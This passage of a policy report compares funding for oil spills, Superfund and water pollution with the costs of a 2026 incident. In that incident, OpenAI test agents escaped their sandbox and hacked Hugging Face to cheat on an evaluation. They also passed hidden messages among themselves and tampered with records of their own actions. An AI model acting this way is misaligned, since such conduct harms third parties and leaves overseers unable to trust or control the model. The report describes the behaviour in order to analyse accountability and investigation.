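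Superfund's history suggests two safeguards for such a fund. Regulators would need to make a company prove it can pay before it deploys a risky system, because it may have no money left after a disaster, and they would need the staff to enforce this. The fund's income should also last as long as the risk, since people may keep using copies of a downloadable AI model for years after its developer has closed. Congress let the original Superfund taxes expire while more than a thousand sites were still on the list, and the present chemical taxes expire at the end of 2031.

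## Oil spills: a standing fund and research paid for by BP

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and released about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which covers petroleum, which Superfund mostly excludes. Like Superfund, the Act makes the spiller pay, but it usually caps the amount, and it keeps a trust fund ready to finance the response immediately. In 2010 a well that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico released about twelve times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. BP then gave $500 million for research on the spill and let outside scientists make most of the decisions about it. This is the closest precedent for an AI developer paying, after an accident, for safety research that it does not run.

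### How the Act divides a bill

A company responsible for a spill must pay for cleanup, damage to natural resources, and economic losses such as a fishing crew's lost earnings. Its only defences are an act of God, an act of war, or the conduct of certain third parties.

The caps differ for ships and offshore wells. For a large double-hulled tanker, the cap was set in 2023 at $2,500 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's size), so a ship of 100,000 gross tons faces at most $250 million for cleanup and damages together. The operator of an offshore well pays for the whole cleanup but owes no more than about $168 million in damages. Neither cap applies if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules. Serious accidents often involve a broken rule, so the caps protect companies less than they seem to.

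Companies also have to prove in advance that they can pay. Ships above 300 gross tons need a certificate, usually backed by insurance, showing that they can pay up to their liability cap. Offshore operators in federal waters must show that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the worst spill they could cause. EPA neglected a similar duty under Superfund for nearly 25 years, but the Coast Guard can turn away a ship without a certificate.

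The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays spill costs that the spiller does not. The Coast Guard runs the fund and can spend up to $150 million a year on responses and claims without waiting for Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). The government then bills the spiller and returns the money to the fund. A company that has paid more than its liability cap can ask the fund for a refund. The fund can spend no more than $1.5 billion on one spill. The table applies these rules to two hypothetical spills from an offshore well in which the liability caps apply.

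| | Moderate spill | Very large spill |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | $300m | $1,000m |
| Damages | $500m | $4,000m |
| Operator pays | $468m | $1,168m |
| Fund pays | $332m | $1,500m |
| Nobody pays under the Act | $0 | $2,332m |

Victims of the very large spill might recover some of the last figure under state law. Otherwise they bear it themselves.

### A tax that keeps lapsing

Most of the fund came from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products. The tax began at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and rose to 9 cents, or about a fifth of a cent per gallon, by 2017. Congress has let it expire three times. The first lapse ran from the end of 1994 to 2006, by which time the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million. The second lasted for all of 2019. The third began on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), and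 Congress does not appear to have revived the tax since. Oil companies still pay the separate Superfund tax, now 18 cents a barrel.

PEER's *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer*, an opinion piece from an environmental group, argued that the latest lapse exposes the country to unnecessary risk. The risk is fairly small for now. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024, more than six times the most it can spend on one spill. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than the withdrawals made by Congress and under the standing rules. Superfund had no comparable reserve when its taxes expired.

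The fund still gets regular use. OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a record of federal budget approvals, includes an emergency advance for the cleanup after the August 2025 explosion at Smitty's Supply, a lubricants plant in Louisiana.

The tax authorities decided in 2011 that crude from oil sands was not "crude oil" for the purposes of the tax, which exempts it. The fund still pays to clean it up when it spills, and if the spiller fails to repay the fund, companies that sold other kinds of oil have paid for the cleanup.

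### The international funds

The United States did not join the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, the system that most other maritime countries use. Under that system, the shipowner pays first, even if it was not at fault, up to a cap that rises with the size of the ship. If the damage exceeds the cap, the main fund pays the rest, up to a combined total of about $280 million. Countries that have joined a supplementary fund can claim up to a little over $1 billion.

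Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year contributes to the funds in proportion to its tonnage. The funds mostly collect this money as claims arise, whereas the American tax built up a reserve beforehand.

A refinery that pays into these funds is hard to classify as a polluter or a beneficiary. It did not steer the ship, and it may never have dealt with the shipowner. But tankers sail because refineries want oil, so the refinery fits the European Commission's looser definition of a polluter as someone who creates the conditions for damage. The link is sometimes closer, as when the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999 and French courts later convicted the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship and been careless in checking it. The refinery benefits from the trade, but a strict beneficiary-pays rule would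 charge those who receive the compensation, mainly fishing crews, hotels and coastal towns.

Oil spill funds are probably best described as making the users of a risky product pay for its accidents. The OECD wanted prices to reflect the cost of pollution, and a charge per tonne of oil does that directly. Like the gambling levy and the Superfund oil tax, the charge does little to make anyone careful. Since 2006 shipowners have voluntarily refunded part of what the funds pay out, which moves some of the cost back to those who control the ships. The American tax falls on much the same companies as the international charge, since refiners and importers pay it. An AI version would charge businesses that buy a lot of computing from frontier developers, rather than the developers.

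### Did spills fall after 1990?

Large tanker spills have become much rarer. ITOPF, a body that tanker owners fund to advise on spills, counts those above 700 tonnes worldwide. They averaged about 25 a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and 2 in the 2010s.

Most of that fall came before the Oil Pollution Act, and it happened all over the world, so an American liability law can explain only a small part of it. Besides changing who pays, the Act required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015, and international rules soon did much the same. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) studied accidents in American waters and estimated that a double hull cut the size of a tanker's spill by 62 per cent on average, and a barge's by 20 per cent.

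Spills in American waters dropped in the early 1990s, when few double-hulled tankers were in service, which is some evidence that liability reduced them. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the Act in 1998 partly credited shipowners' new awareness of what a spill could cost them. It also credited tighter inspections by ports and oil companies, but these are hard to separate from liability because oil companies inspect ships partly to avoid being sued. Liability probably helped, especially in the first few years, but nobody has isolated its effect convincingly, and offshore drilling is a large counterexample.

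### What Deepwater Horizon cost

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. At the time, the company responsible for a spill from an offshore well had to pay the full cost of cleanup, but its liability for damages was capped at only $75 million.

BP promised within weeks to pay all legitimate claims regardless of the cap, and under pressure from the White House it set aside $20 billion for them. In October 2010 it formally gave up the cap in court. Giving up the cap was less generous than it sounds, because a finding of gross negligence would have removed it anyway, and a federal judge made that finding in 2014. BP also wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf, which would have been difficult if it had refused to pay thousands of fishermen.

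The Congressional Research Service reports that BP and the other responsible parties paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, including cleanup, compensation and penalties. BP could deduct much of its share from its taxable profits, so other taxpayers bore part of the cost.

As Congress intended, the trust fund paid government agencies for their work at sea and on the beaches, and the Coast Guard billed BP. GAO found that by mid-2011 the spill had used more than $600 million of the $1 billion the fund could then spend on one incident, while BP had paid the government about $700 million. The fund gained from the spill in the long run, because a penalty settlement brings it $76 million a year until 2031.

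All this depended on BP being rich. A company worth $5 billion would have gone bankrupt, and even after the fund had spent its $1 billion, the people of the Gulf coast would have borne most of the loss.

### Research that BP paid for

BP's chief scientist, Ellen Williams, called Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, while the well was still leaking. Their call led to the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI), which BP announced on 24 May 2010, promising $500 million over ten years. That is less than 1 per cent of what the spill eventually cost, but about 50 times the size of the AI Safety Fund.

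BP quickly gave out $40 million in early research grants, mostly to universities in the Gulf states, so that scientists could collect samples before the evidence disappeared. In June the White House told BP to consult the states' governors about the rest of the money, and Mascarelli wrote in *White House stalls oil-slick research* that the order had thrown the plans into turmoil. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Don’t spill gulf research funds* (2010) called the order a bad decision that put politics ahead of science. One of the six scientists BP had recruited to judge proposals also objected, according to Inside Higher Ed. The full plan came out only at the end of September, when BP (2010) announced a partnership with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a body formed by the five Gulf states.

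BP and the Alliance signed a contract in March 2011. An annotated version from GoMRI (2015) sets out who controlled what.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the 20-member research board | BP chose ten, the Alliance ten |
| Choosing which projects to fund | The board alone |
| Changing the research themes | The board, if BP agreed |
| Wording each call for proposals | The board, if BP and the Alliance approved |
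| Publishing results | The researchers |
| Ending the arrangement early | BP, on limited grounds |

The board could not include BP employees or political appointees, and its members could not apply for grants, although their universities could. Outside experts reviewed each proposal under rules borrowed from the National Science Foundation.

BP seems to have made little use of its power to appoint members. Colwell picked the scientists for BP's ten seats, and GoMRI's *Research Board* says that BP neither suggested nor rejected anyone. The governors each nominated two people for the other ten seats.

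Researchers owned their results and did not need BP's permission to publish, with two exceptions. A researcher who had asked BP for confidential information had to show BP the draft 60 days before anyone else saw it, and BP could delete that information. BP could also ask for a delay of up to 60 days to allow a patent application. Grantees had to put their data in a public archive within a year of collecting it or when they published, whichever came first.

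The contract still gave BP more power than the word "independent" suggests. BP could remove any of its ten appointees at any time without giving a reason. If the board could not agree, a decision needed the votes of two-thirds of its 20 members, so seven could block a grant. Any money the board did not award dropped out of that year's budget, and BP could design another way to spend it after consulting the board. BP paid quarterly rather than handing over the $500 million at the start, so its collapse would have put the research at risk. The contract also exempted the programme's meetings and documents from state open-records laws.

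None of this proves that BP misused its position, but a developer with worse intentions could benefit much more from the same contract.

### What the money produced

Over the decade the board issued six calls for proposals. Including BP's early grants, more than $410 million went to research, and administration took about a tenth of the total budget. Individual grants ranged from about $41,000 to $21 million. GoMRI counts nearly 4,500 researchers and more than 1,700 scientific publications, roughly one publication for every $240,000 of research money. The programme also helped train about 1,200 graduate students and paid in advance to keep its data archive running until 2030.

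Some of the findings were inconvenient for BP. For instance, researchers showed how clumps of mucus and dead plankton carried oil down to the seabed, where it was out of sight and could harm the creatures living there.

In *From Disaster to Understanding*, Zimmermann, Feldman and colleagues (2021) judged the programme immensely successful and credited the board with keeping it independent. They helped to run it, so their praise should carry somewhat less weight, but they also report that it brought in public health experts too late, had no plan for dividing money between its themes, and waited too long to start drawing the results together.

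### The critics

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, objected as soon as BP announced the programme. NRDC's *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf* argued that whoever funds the research decides which questions matter. A funder might pay for a count of the fish eggs that died in the spring but not for a study of how those deaths affected bluefin tuna years later. The group wanted BP to give the money to an independent body such as the National Academy of Sciences.

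The suspicion was reasonable because BP had so much at stake. The federal penalty could reach $4,300 for every barrel spilled, so raising the estimate by a million barrels could add $4.3 billion to BP's bill. In the court case over the spill, scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped measure the flow had to hand over their emails, as WBUR reported in *Woods Hole Scientists Forced To Turn Over Emails About BP Spill* (2012). BP separately hired scientists for its legal defence. Their contracts barred them from publishing for at least three years, or until the government approved a restoration plan, according to Bresnahan's *BP accused of 'buying academic silence'* (2010).

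Emails that Greenpeace obtained show that some BP staff also wanted to steer the independent research money. In June 2010, a BP environmental expert asked colleagues whether they could "direct" it to a specific study, according to DeSmog's *Emails Reveal BP Attempted To Manipulate Oil Spill Studies* (2011). But he wrote that nine months before BP signed the contract, and Newser's *Emails Show BP Trying to Tamper With Oil Spill Studies* noted that the emails do not show that BP succeeded. The contract let only the board choose projects, which suggests that the early criticism helped.

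Some concern remained about who chose the research questions. GoMRI's five themes covered where the oil went, how it broke down, how it affected wildlife, how it affected people, and how to detect and clean up spills. None covered why the well blew out or how to drill more safely, and the board could not add a theme without BP's consent. An AI developer that copied this model after an accident could pay for a decade of excellent research into the damage without funding any research into how it had trained and tested the system.

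Settlements of criminal charges against BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, filled that gap. The Justice Department directed $500 million of the money to the National Academy of Sciences for a second programme, whose subjects include the safety of offshore oil systems. The National Academies' *The Gulf Research Program* (2014) describes an endowment, paid in between 2013 and 2018, that the Academy must spend within 30 years. The companies have no say in how the Academy uses it.

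## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: who paid for the response

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet while the company was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find ways of cheating on the test. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, and the company took about a week to realise that its models were responsible.

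AI has nothing like the oil spill fund, which pays for a response immediately and bills the spiller later. Each organisation therefore paid for its own part of the response, and few have published the cost.

| Cost | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's investigation and repairs | No public figure | Hugging Face |
| Computing power for OpenAI's inquiry | $4m–15m, probably about $7m | OpenAI, perhaps from its existing research budget |
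| OpenAI's outside advisers | No public figure | OpenAI |
| Independent investigators' time | No fee | METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that rely mainly on donations |
| Model usage for the independent investigation | About $400,000 | OpenAI, as free credits |
| Senate inquiries | No public figure | US taxpayers |

### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face had to respond to the attack before it knew whom it could ask to pay. It cut the intruders off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges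 independent root-cause investigations*.

Hugging Face's staff reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. They published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later confirmed in its technical report that the intruders had run code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and copied four private code repositories. After a break-in like this, a company generally has to replace every password and key the intruders may have seen, and check or rebuild the affected machines. Hugging Face does not appear to have published what any of this cost in staff time, outside help or lost business.

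Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to release the full records of what OpenAI's agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* noted that he was not asking for cash or for damages in court. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* covered them. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reported that Delangue described "good conversations" with the company on 31 July, but that it was unclear whether the computing power would ever arrive. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a payment since.

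If OpenAI agreed, the $100 million would pay for defences that many people could use, which makes it more like BP's research money than the compensation BP paid to fishermen. It might also cost OpenAI much less than $100 million. OpenAI reportedly keeps about 70 per cent of what customers pay for model usage after covering computing costs, so $100 million of usage at customer prices would cost it about $30 million. If Delangue meant time on the chips themselves, valued at what OpenAI pays for them, the cost would be the full $100 million.

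The courts have not settled the matter either. A lawsuit over the hack seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the grounds that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Such an order might prevent future damage, but it would not by itself compensate Hugging Face.

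By late July OpenAI had found that its agents had breached four services besides Hugging Face, and Sam Altman told reporters there could be more. Even less is known about those services' costs.

### What OpenAI spent on its own inquiry

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of graphics-processor time on the investigation, mostly to have AI models search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, settled on about $7 million as a safe estimate. Seven million dollars is roughly two-thirds of everything the AI Safety Fund has received since 2023. The final cost is probably higher, since OpenAI did not publish its findings until 26 August.

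It is less clear that OpenAI spent any extra money. It may have moved chips from other research, and one of its security engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". If so, the response delayed research rather than adding to OpenAI's spending. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings and suggest improvements. It has not said what they charged.

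OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to pay for the response. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether it could control its models. Those reasons apply much more to a public incident than to one only the developer knows about.

### Three people and $400,000 of credits

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their standard policy. But they accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

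Donors therefore paid for the investigators' time. METR could afford it, as it says it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, partly for investigating incidents. As a rough guess, the investigators cost less than the machines. If all three worked full-time for the four weeks between the agreement with OpenAI and publication, at $30,000 a month each including overheads, the total would be $90,000.

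The credits were worth $400,000 at customer prices, so at a 70 per cent margin they cost OpenAI perhaps $120,000. On these figures OpenAI spent nearly 60 times as much on computing for its own inquiry as on computing for the independent one.

The investigators could not have done their work without the credits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them. The investigators relied instead on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

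GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. It accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model for nearly all the rest. The investigators describe three problems with relying on GPT-5.6 Sol.

- It made mistakes. In one case it missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.
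- It could have lied. The investigators found no case of this, but they "cannot rule out" that it deliberately misled them, and are not confident they would have noticed.

The third and most unusual problem is that the investigators' main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the company they were investigating and was itself under investigation. A human accountant might also protect a colleague when examining their books, but an audit firm can send somebody else. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) highlights the investigators' warning that relying on the model could have weakened the inquiry. The investigators checked samples by hand, and many of their findings were unflattering to the models, so there is little reason to think that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed the main events, though smaller omissions would be much harder to spot.

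Paying in credits made this problem worse. Credits can buy only what OpenAI sells, whereas with $400,000 in cash the investigators could have hired more people or bought usage of another company's model, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to read its records. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use the credits. It raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute during the first visit to 400 million during the third. This helped a great deal, but a company can also slow an investigation by refusing such permission.

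### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week of it. The investigation did not cover the unauthorised messages OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other since May, or their continued compromise of the company's own systems after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes.

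A day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for how such investigations should work. The table compares the access METR wanted with the access the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of the incident | Records covering a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant message activity from 7 to 13 July |
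| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for the cause | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said it had shut the research model down and that its own researchers could not use it either. The company had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data. It also provided more than a thousand transcripts in full.

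OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It used this power to protect its intellectual property, for example by limiting direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators' statement on redactions says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is useful because they would have found it awkward to sign if OpenAI had cut something damaging. Readers still have to trust their judgement about what was important.

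The investigators refused a fee but still had reasons to be gentle with OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time. They say these concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A company that controls access can therefore influence an auditor even without paying it.

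### The critics

Some critics argued that an investigation is not independent if its subject chooses the questions, supplies the tools and can edit the report. In a letter to Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) made a similar complaint, citing the *New York Times* to say that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website from agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and used the episode to argue for mandatory independent audits.

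Freedman and Hadfield (2026) had already objected that the public knew about this and similar incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That slightly overstates the case here, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it first. But without OpenAI's cooperation, outsiders might have taken much longer to learn who was behind it, and could not have read the models' reasoning.

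The critics are right about the report's limits, but it is still useful. The investigators published facts that OpenAI had little reason to advertise, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had tampered with the records of their own actions. They also described the report's limits in detail. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week, but it contains almost no information about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a court, regulator or insurer deciding who should pay would most want to know.

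Outside investigators later filled one of the gaps. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. The testing again depended on OpenAI's agreement.

### An accident board for AI

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Congress funds the board from general taxation, so neither the airline nor the manufacturer pays for the inquiry. The board can compel companies to produce evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and their records. Airlines and manufacturers contribute staff time because they know the aircraft best, but the board excludes those staff from its analysis.

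Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a similar body for AI. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". Their proposed agency could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could investigate only after clearly defined events, would have to stick to the incident, and would keep some confidential information secret.

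There is a good case for paying for such a board through taxes. A published account of why one company's safeguards failed can help every other developer, and is therefore a public good. Taxpayer funding also means the company under investigation can't threaten to withdraw the money. Taxpayers would be covering a cost the developer created, but Congress could bill the developer afterwards without giving it any say over the findings.

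To investigate an incident of this size, an AI board would need a lot of computing power as well as legal powers and investigators. Ideally, it would also have models from several companies, so that it didn't have to use a company's models to analyse an incident that company was suspected of causing. The board could use its legal powers to obtain the records and its budget to analyse them elsewhere.

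It would also have to find out about incidents. An agent that escapes from a test may leave traces only on its developer's computers, whereas a plane crash is hard to hide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites these systems as a source of lessons about root causes.

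METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to commission deep investigations of the worst, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. If each of the 44 had needed $400,000 of model usage, the total would have been $17.6 million. Most would need far less, so the cost looks manageable even for donors, let alone the developers or a government. Access is a harder problem than cost because METR can only request it.

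For now, the publicly funded part of the investigation consists mainly of questions from politicians. Blumenthal's letter gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, and Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. Senators can attract attention and put pressure on a company, but they have no standing team of engineers who can examine a thousand transcripts.

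### Who pays to fix the flaws that AI finds

The incident also created work for people with no connection to Hugging Face. In June OpenAI's agents had discovered a previously unknown flaw in a program made by the software company JFrog, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog on 6 July. Someone has to write a fix for a flaw like this, and every organisation that runs its own copy of the program has to install it. If 5,000 organisations each spent four hours on this at $75 an hour, the total for this one flaw would be $1.5 million, nearly four times the value of the investigators' credits. Because the cost is spread across so many organisations, nobody bills anyone for it.

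These costs are likely to grow as models get better at finding flaws. A model can search a program by itself, but a person who knows the program usually has to check that each flaw is real and that the fix doesn't break something else. A software company can assign an engineer to do this and recover the cost through its prices. But much of the software that businesses rely on is free, and volunteers maintain some of it. A volunteer who receives 20 reports of flaws has to deal with them in their spare time or leave users exposed.

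AI companies have started to contribute. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help protect critical services with AI tools, training and technical aid, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build free defensive tools (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offers usage credits for finding and fixing flaws in important software and donates to open-source groups.

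Credits make it cheaper to find flaws, and models can draft repairs, but credits don't pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing those repairs. More credits without more cash could even leave maintainers with more known flaws and no more time to fix them. Donations can pay for that time, and companies can provide it by lending their engineers.

The rest of the cost falls on software makers, the organisations that install the fixes, and volunteers. It is debatable who should pay under the polluter-pays principle. Many of the flaws existed for years before any AI model found them, so whoever wrote the software is responsible for part of the cost. AI developers made the repairs urgent by building models that can find and exploit the flaws quickly. A seller of commercial software can pay for repairs and pass the cost on to its customers. Free software has no seller to charge, and the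 companies that earn the most from using it can leave the repairs to others.

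## Water pollution: taxpayers, polluters and downstream users

Oil spills are sudden, but sewage, fertiliser and traces of medicine flow into rivers every day, so most of the money spent on this daily pollution goes on prevention. Governments have tried all three ways of paying for it. In the United States, federal taxpayers paid for sewage works. Florida's voters and the European Union's legislators voted to make polluters pay. New York City, whose residents drink the water, pays farmers and landowners upstream to keep it clean.

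### Federal grants for sewage works

President Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act of 1972 because of its "unconscionable" cost, but Congress overrode him, according to Keiser and Shapiro's *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (2016), an early summary of their research. The Act required cities to improve their sewage treatment and gave them federal grants to build treatment plants. The grants initially covered 75 per cent of construction costs, and through the early 1980s they were the federal government's second-largest infrastructure programme.

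The full study, which Keiser and Shapiro released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019, uses 50 million pollution readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and a model of how all the country's rivers connect. Keiser and Shapiro compared the water downstream of a treatment plant with the water upstream, before and after the plant received a grant. Factories were cleaning up at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison of the downstream water alone would have been misleading. A drought or a new rule for factories would usually affect both stretches of river, whereas a better treatment plant helps only the lower one.

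They found that the share of American waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001, partly because of the grants. Making one mile of river fishable for a year cost about $1.5 million. The grants account for $650 billion of spending in total.

Keiser and Shapiro found that cities seldom took a federal grant for a plant they were going to build anyway and spent the savings on something else. That is better than some laboratory experiments on displaced giving would suggest. One likely reason is that cities had to contribute their own share to get the federal money.

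The measured benefits were much smaller than the cost. The Regulatory Review's *Diving Into the Benefits of the Clean Water Act* (2019) reports that the average grant was $32 million, while houses near the affected water gained only $7 million in value. But house prices reflect only what local buyers notice and care about, so they leave out the benefits to anglers who travel from elsewhere and to people who value a clean river they never visit. Iowa State University's *Keiser*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that the estimate may be too low. House prices would also leave out health gains that buyers don't know about, though for infants these seem to be worth less than $29 billion, a small part of what the programme cost.

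Other federal rules on rivers and lakes have the same problem. A research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, cites a summary of 240 federal regulations from 1992 to 2017, in which surface water was the only one of five categories where estimated costs exceeded estimated benefits. This could be because cleaning up rivers and lakes is poor value or because economists measure the benefits badly, and the evidence doesn't clearly show which.

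The design of the grants probably explains part of the cost. A city that pays a quarter of the price of a $100 million plant has reason to build it if its own residents would gain $25 million. The plant is worth building if towns downstream gain the other $75 million, but the federal share was the same whether the river flowed past a million people or almost none. Keiser and Shapiro contrast the grants with the Clean Air Act, which relies partly on emissions trading. Under trading, a factory that can cut its pollution cheaply cuts more than it has to and sells its spare permits to one that can't. The grants gave nobody a similar reason to look for the cheapest cleanup.

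### Florida's rule that polluters pay

South of Lake Okeechobee, fertiliser from sugar cane fields drains towards the Everglades, a wetland whose plants and animals are adapted to water with very little phosphorus. In 1996, nearly 70 per cent of Florida's voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that made those who polluted the Everglades from the farming area "primarily responsible" for the cost of reducing that pollution. On the same day, after an expensive campaign by the growers, voters rejected a second amendment that would have charged a penny on each pound of sugar, which left Florida with no new charge to put the first amendment into effect.

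The state's attorney general, Robert Butterworth, believed that the amendment obliged polluters to pay whether or not the legislature acted. But the Florida Supreme Court held that it was not self-executing, so nobody could enforce it until the legislature passed a law to implement it. The amendment did not say how to work out each farm's share, which costs counted or who would collect the money. The legislature never passed such a law. Growers continued to pay a tax on each acre under a 1994 statute, which predated the amendment and did not aim to recover their full share.

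The best-known estimate of who pays comes from RTI International's *Enterprise Assessment for the Reduction of Nutrient Pollution in South Florida Waters* (2012). RTI is an independent research institute, but its client was the Everglades Foundation, a conservation charity that wanted the growers to pay more. Stormwater's *Pollution Cleanup in Florida Everglades Falls on Taxpayers* reports the study's main findings. Agriculture caused 76 per cent of the phosphorus flowing into the Everglades and paid 24 per cent of the cost of removing it, which was roughly $106 million a year. Taxpayers and local utility customers paid most of the rest.

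| | Share | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| What agriculture paid | 24% | $25m |
| What it would owe on RTI's estimate of its pollution | 76% | $81m |
| What it would owe on a lower estimate from state records | 62% | $66m |

SEJ's *Sugar Industry Accused of Dodging Everglades Clean-Up Costs* (2014), an excerpt from a Florida newspaper report, gives the lower estimate. Even by that estimate, the growers pay less than half of their share, so the conclusion doesn't depend on trusting a study funded by a campaigning charity.

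The state mostly cleaned the water after it had left the farms. By 2017, the state had spent about $2 billion on artificial wetlands that filter out phosphorus, according to Central Florida Public Media's *For Sugar Environmental Impact in Florida Look to Policy Rather Than Pollution* (2017). RTI found that changes farmers made on their own land removed phosphorus for $47 a pound, while another method cost about $350, according to Audubon Florida's *Audubon's Everglades Water Quality Advocacy Validated by New Study*. If the growers had had to pay for the whole cleanup, they would have had a strong reason to use the $47 method as much as possible, but that reason was much weaker because the public paid for most of it. The cheaper method alone would probably not have been enough, since a farm can hold back only so much phosphorus.

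The cleanup is unfinished. In April 2026, Inside Climate News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* described a report which found that the Everglades were not on track to meet a water standard due to take effect in May. The state replied that pollution was nearly within the limits.

### Europe's charge on medicines and cosmetics

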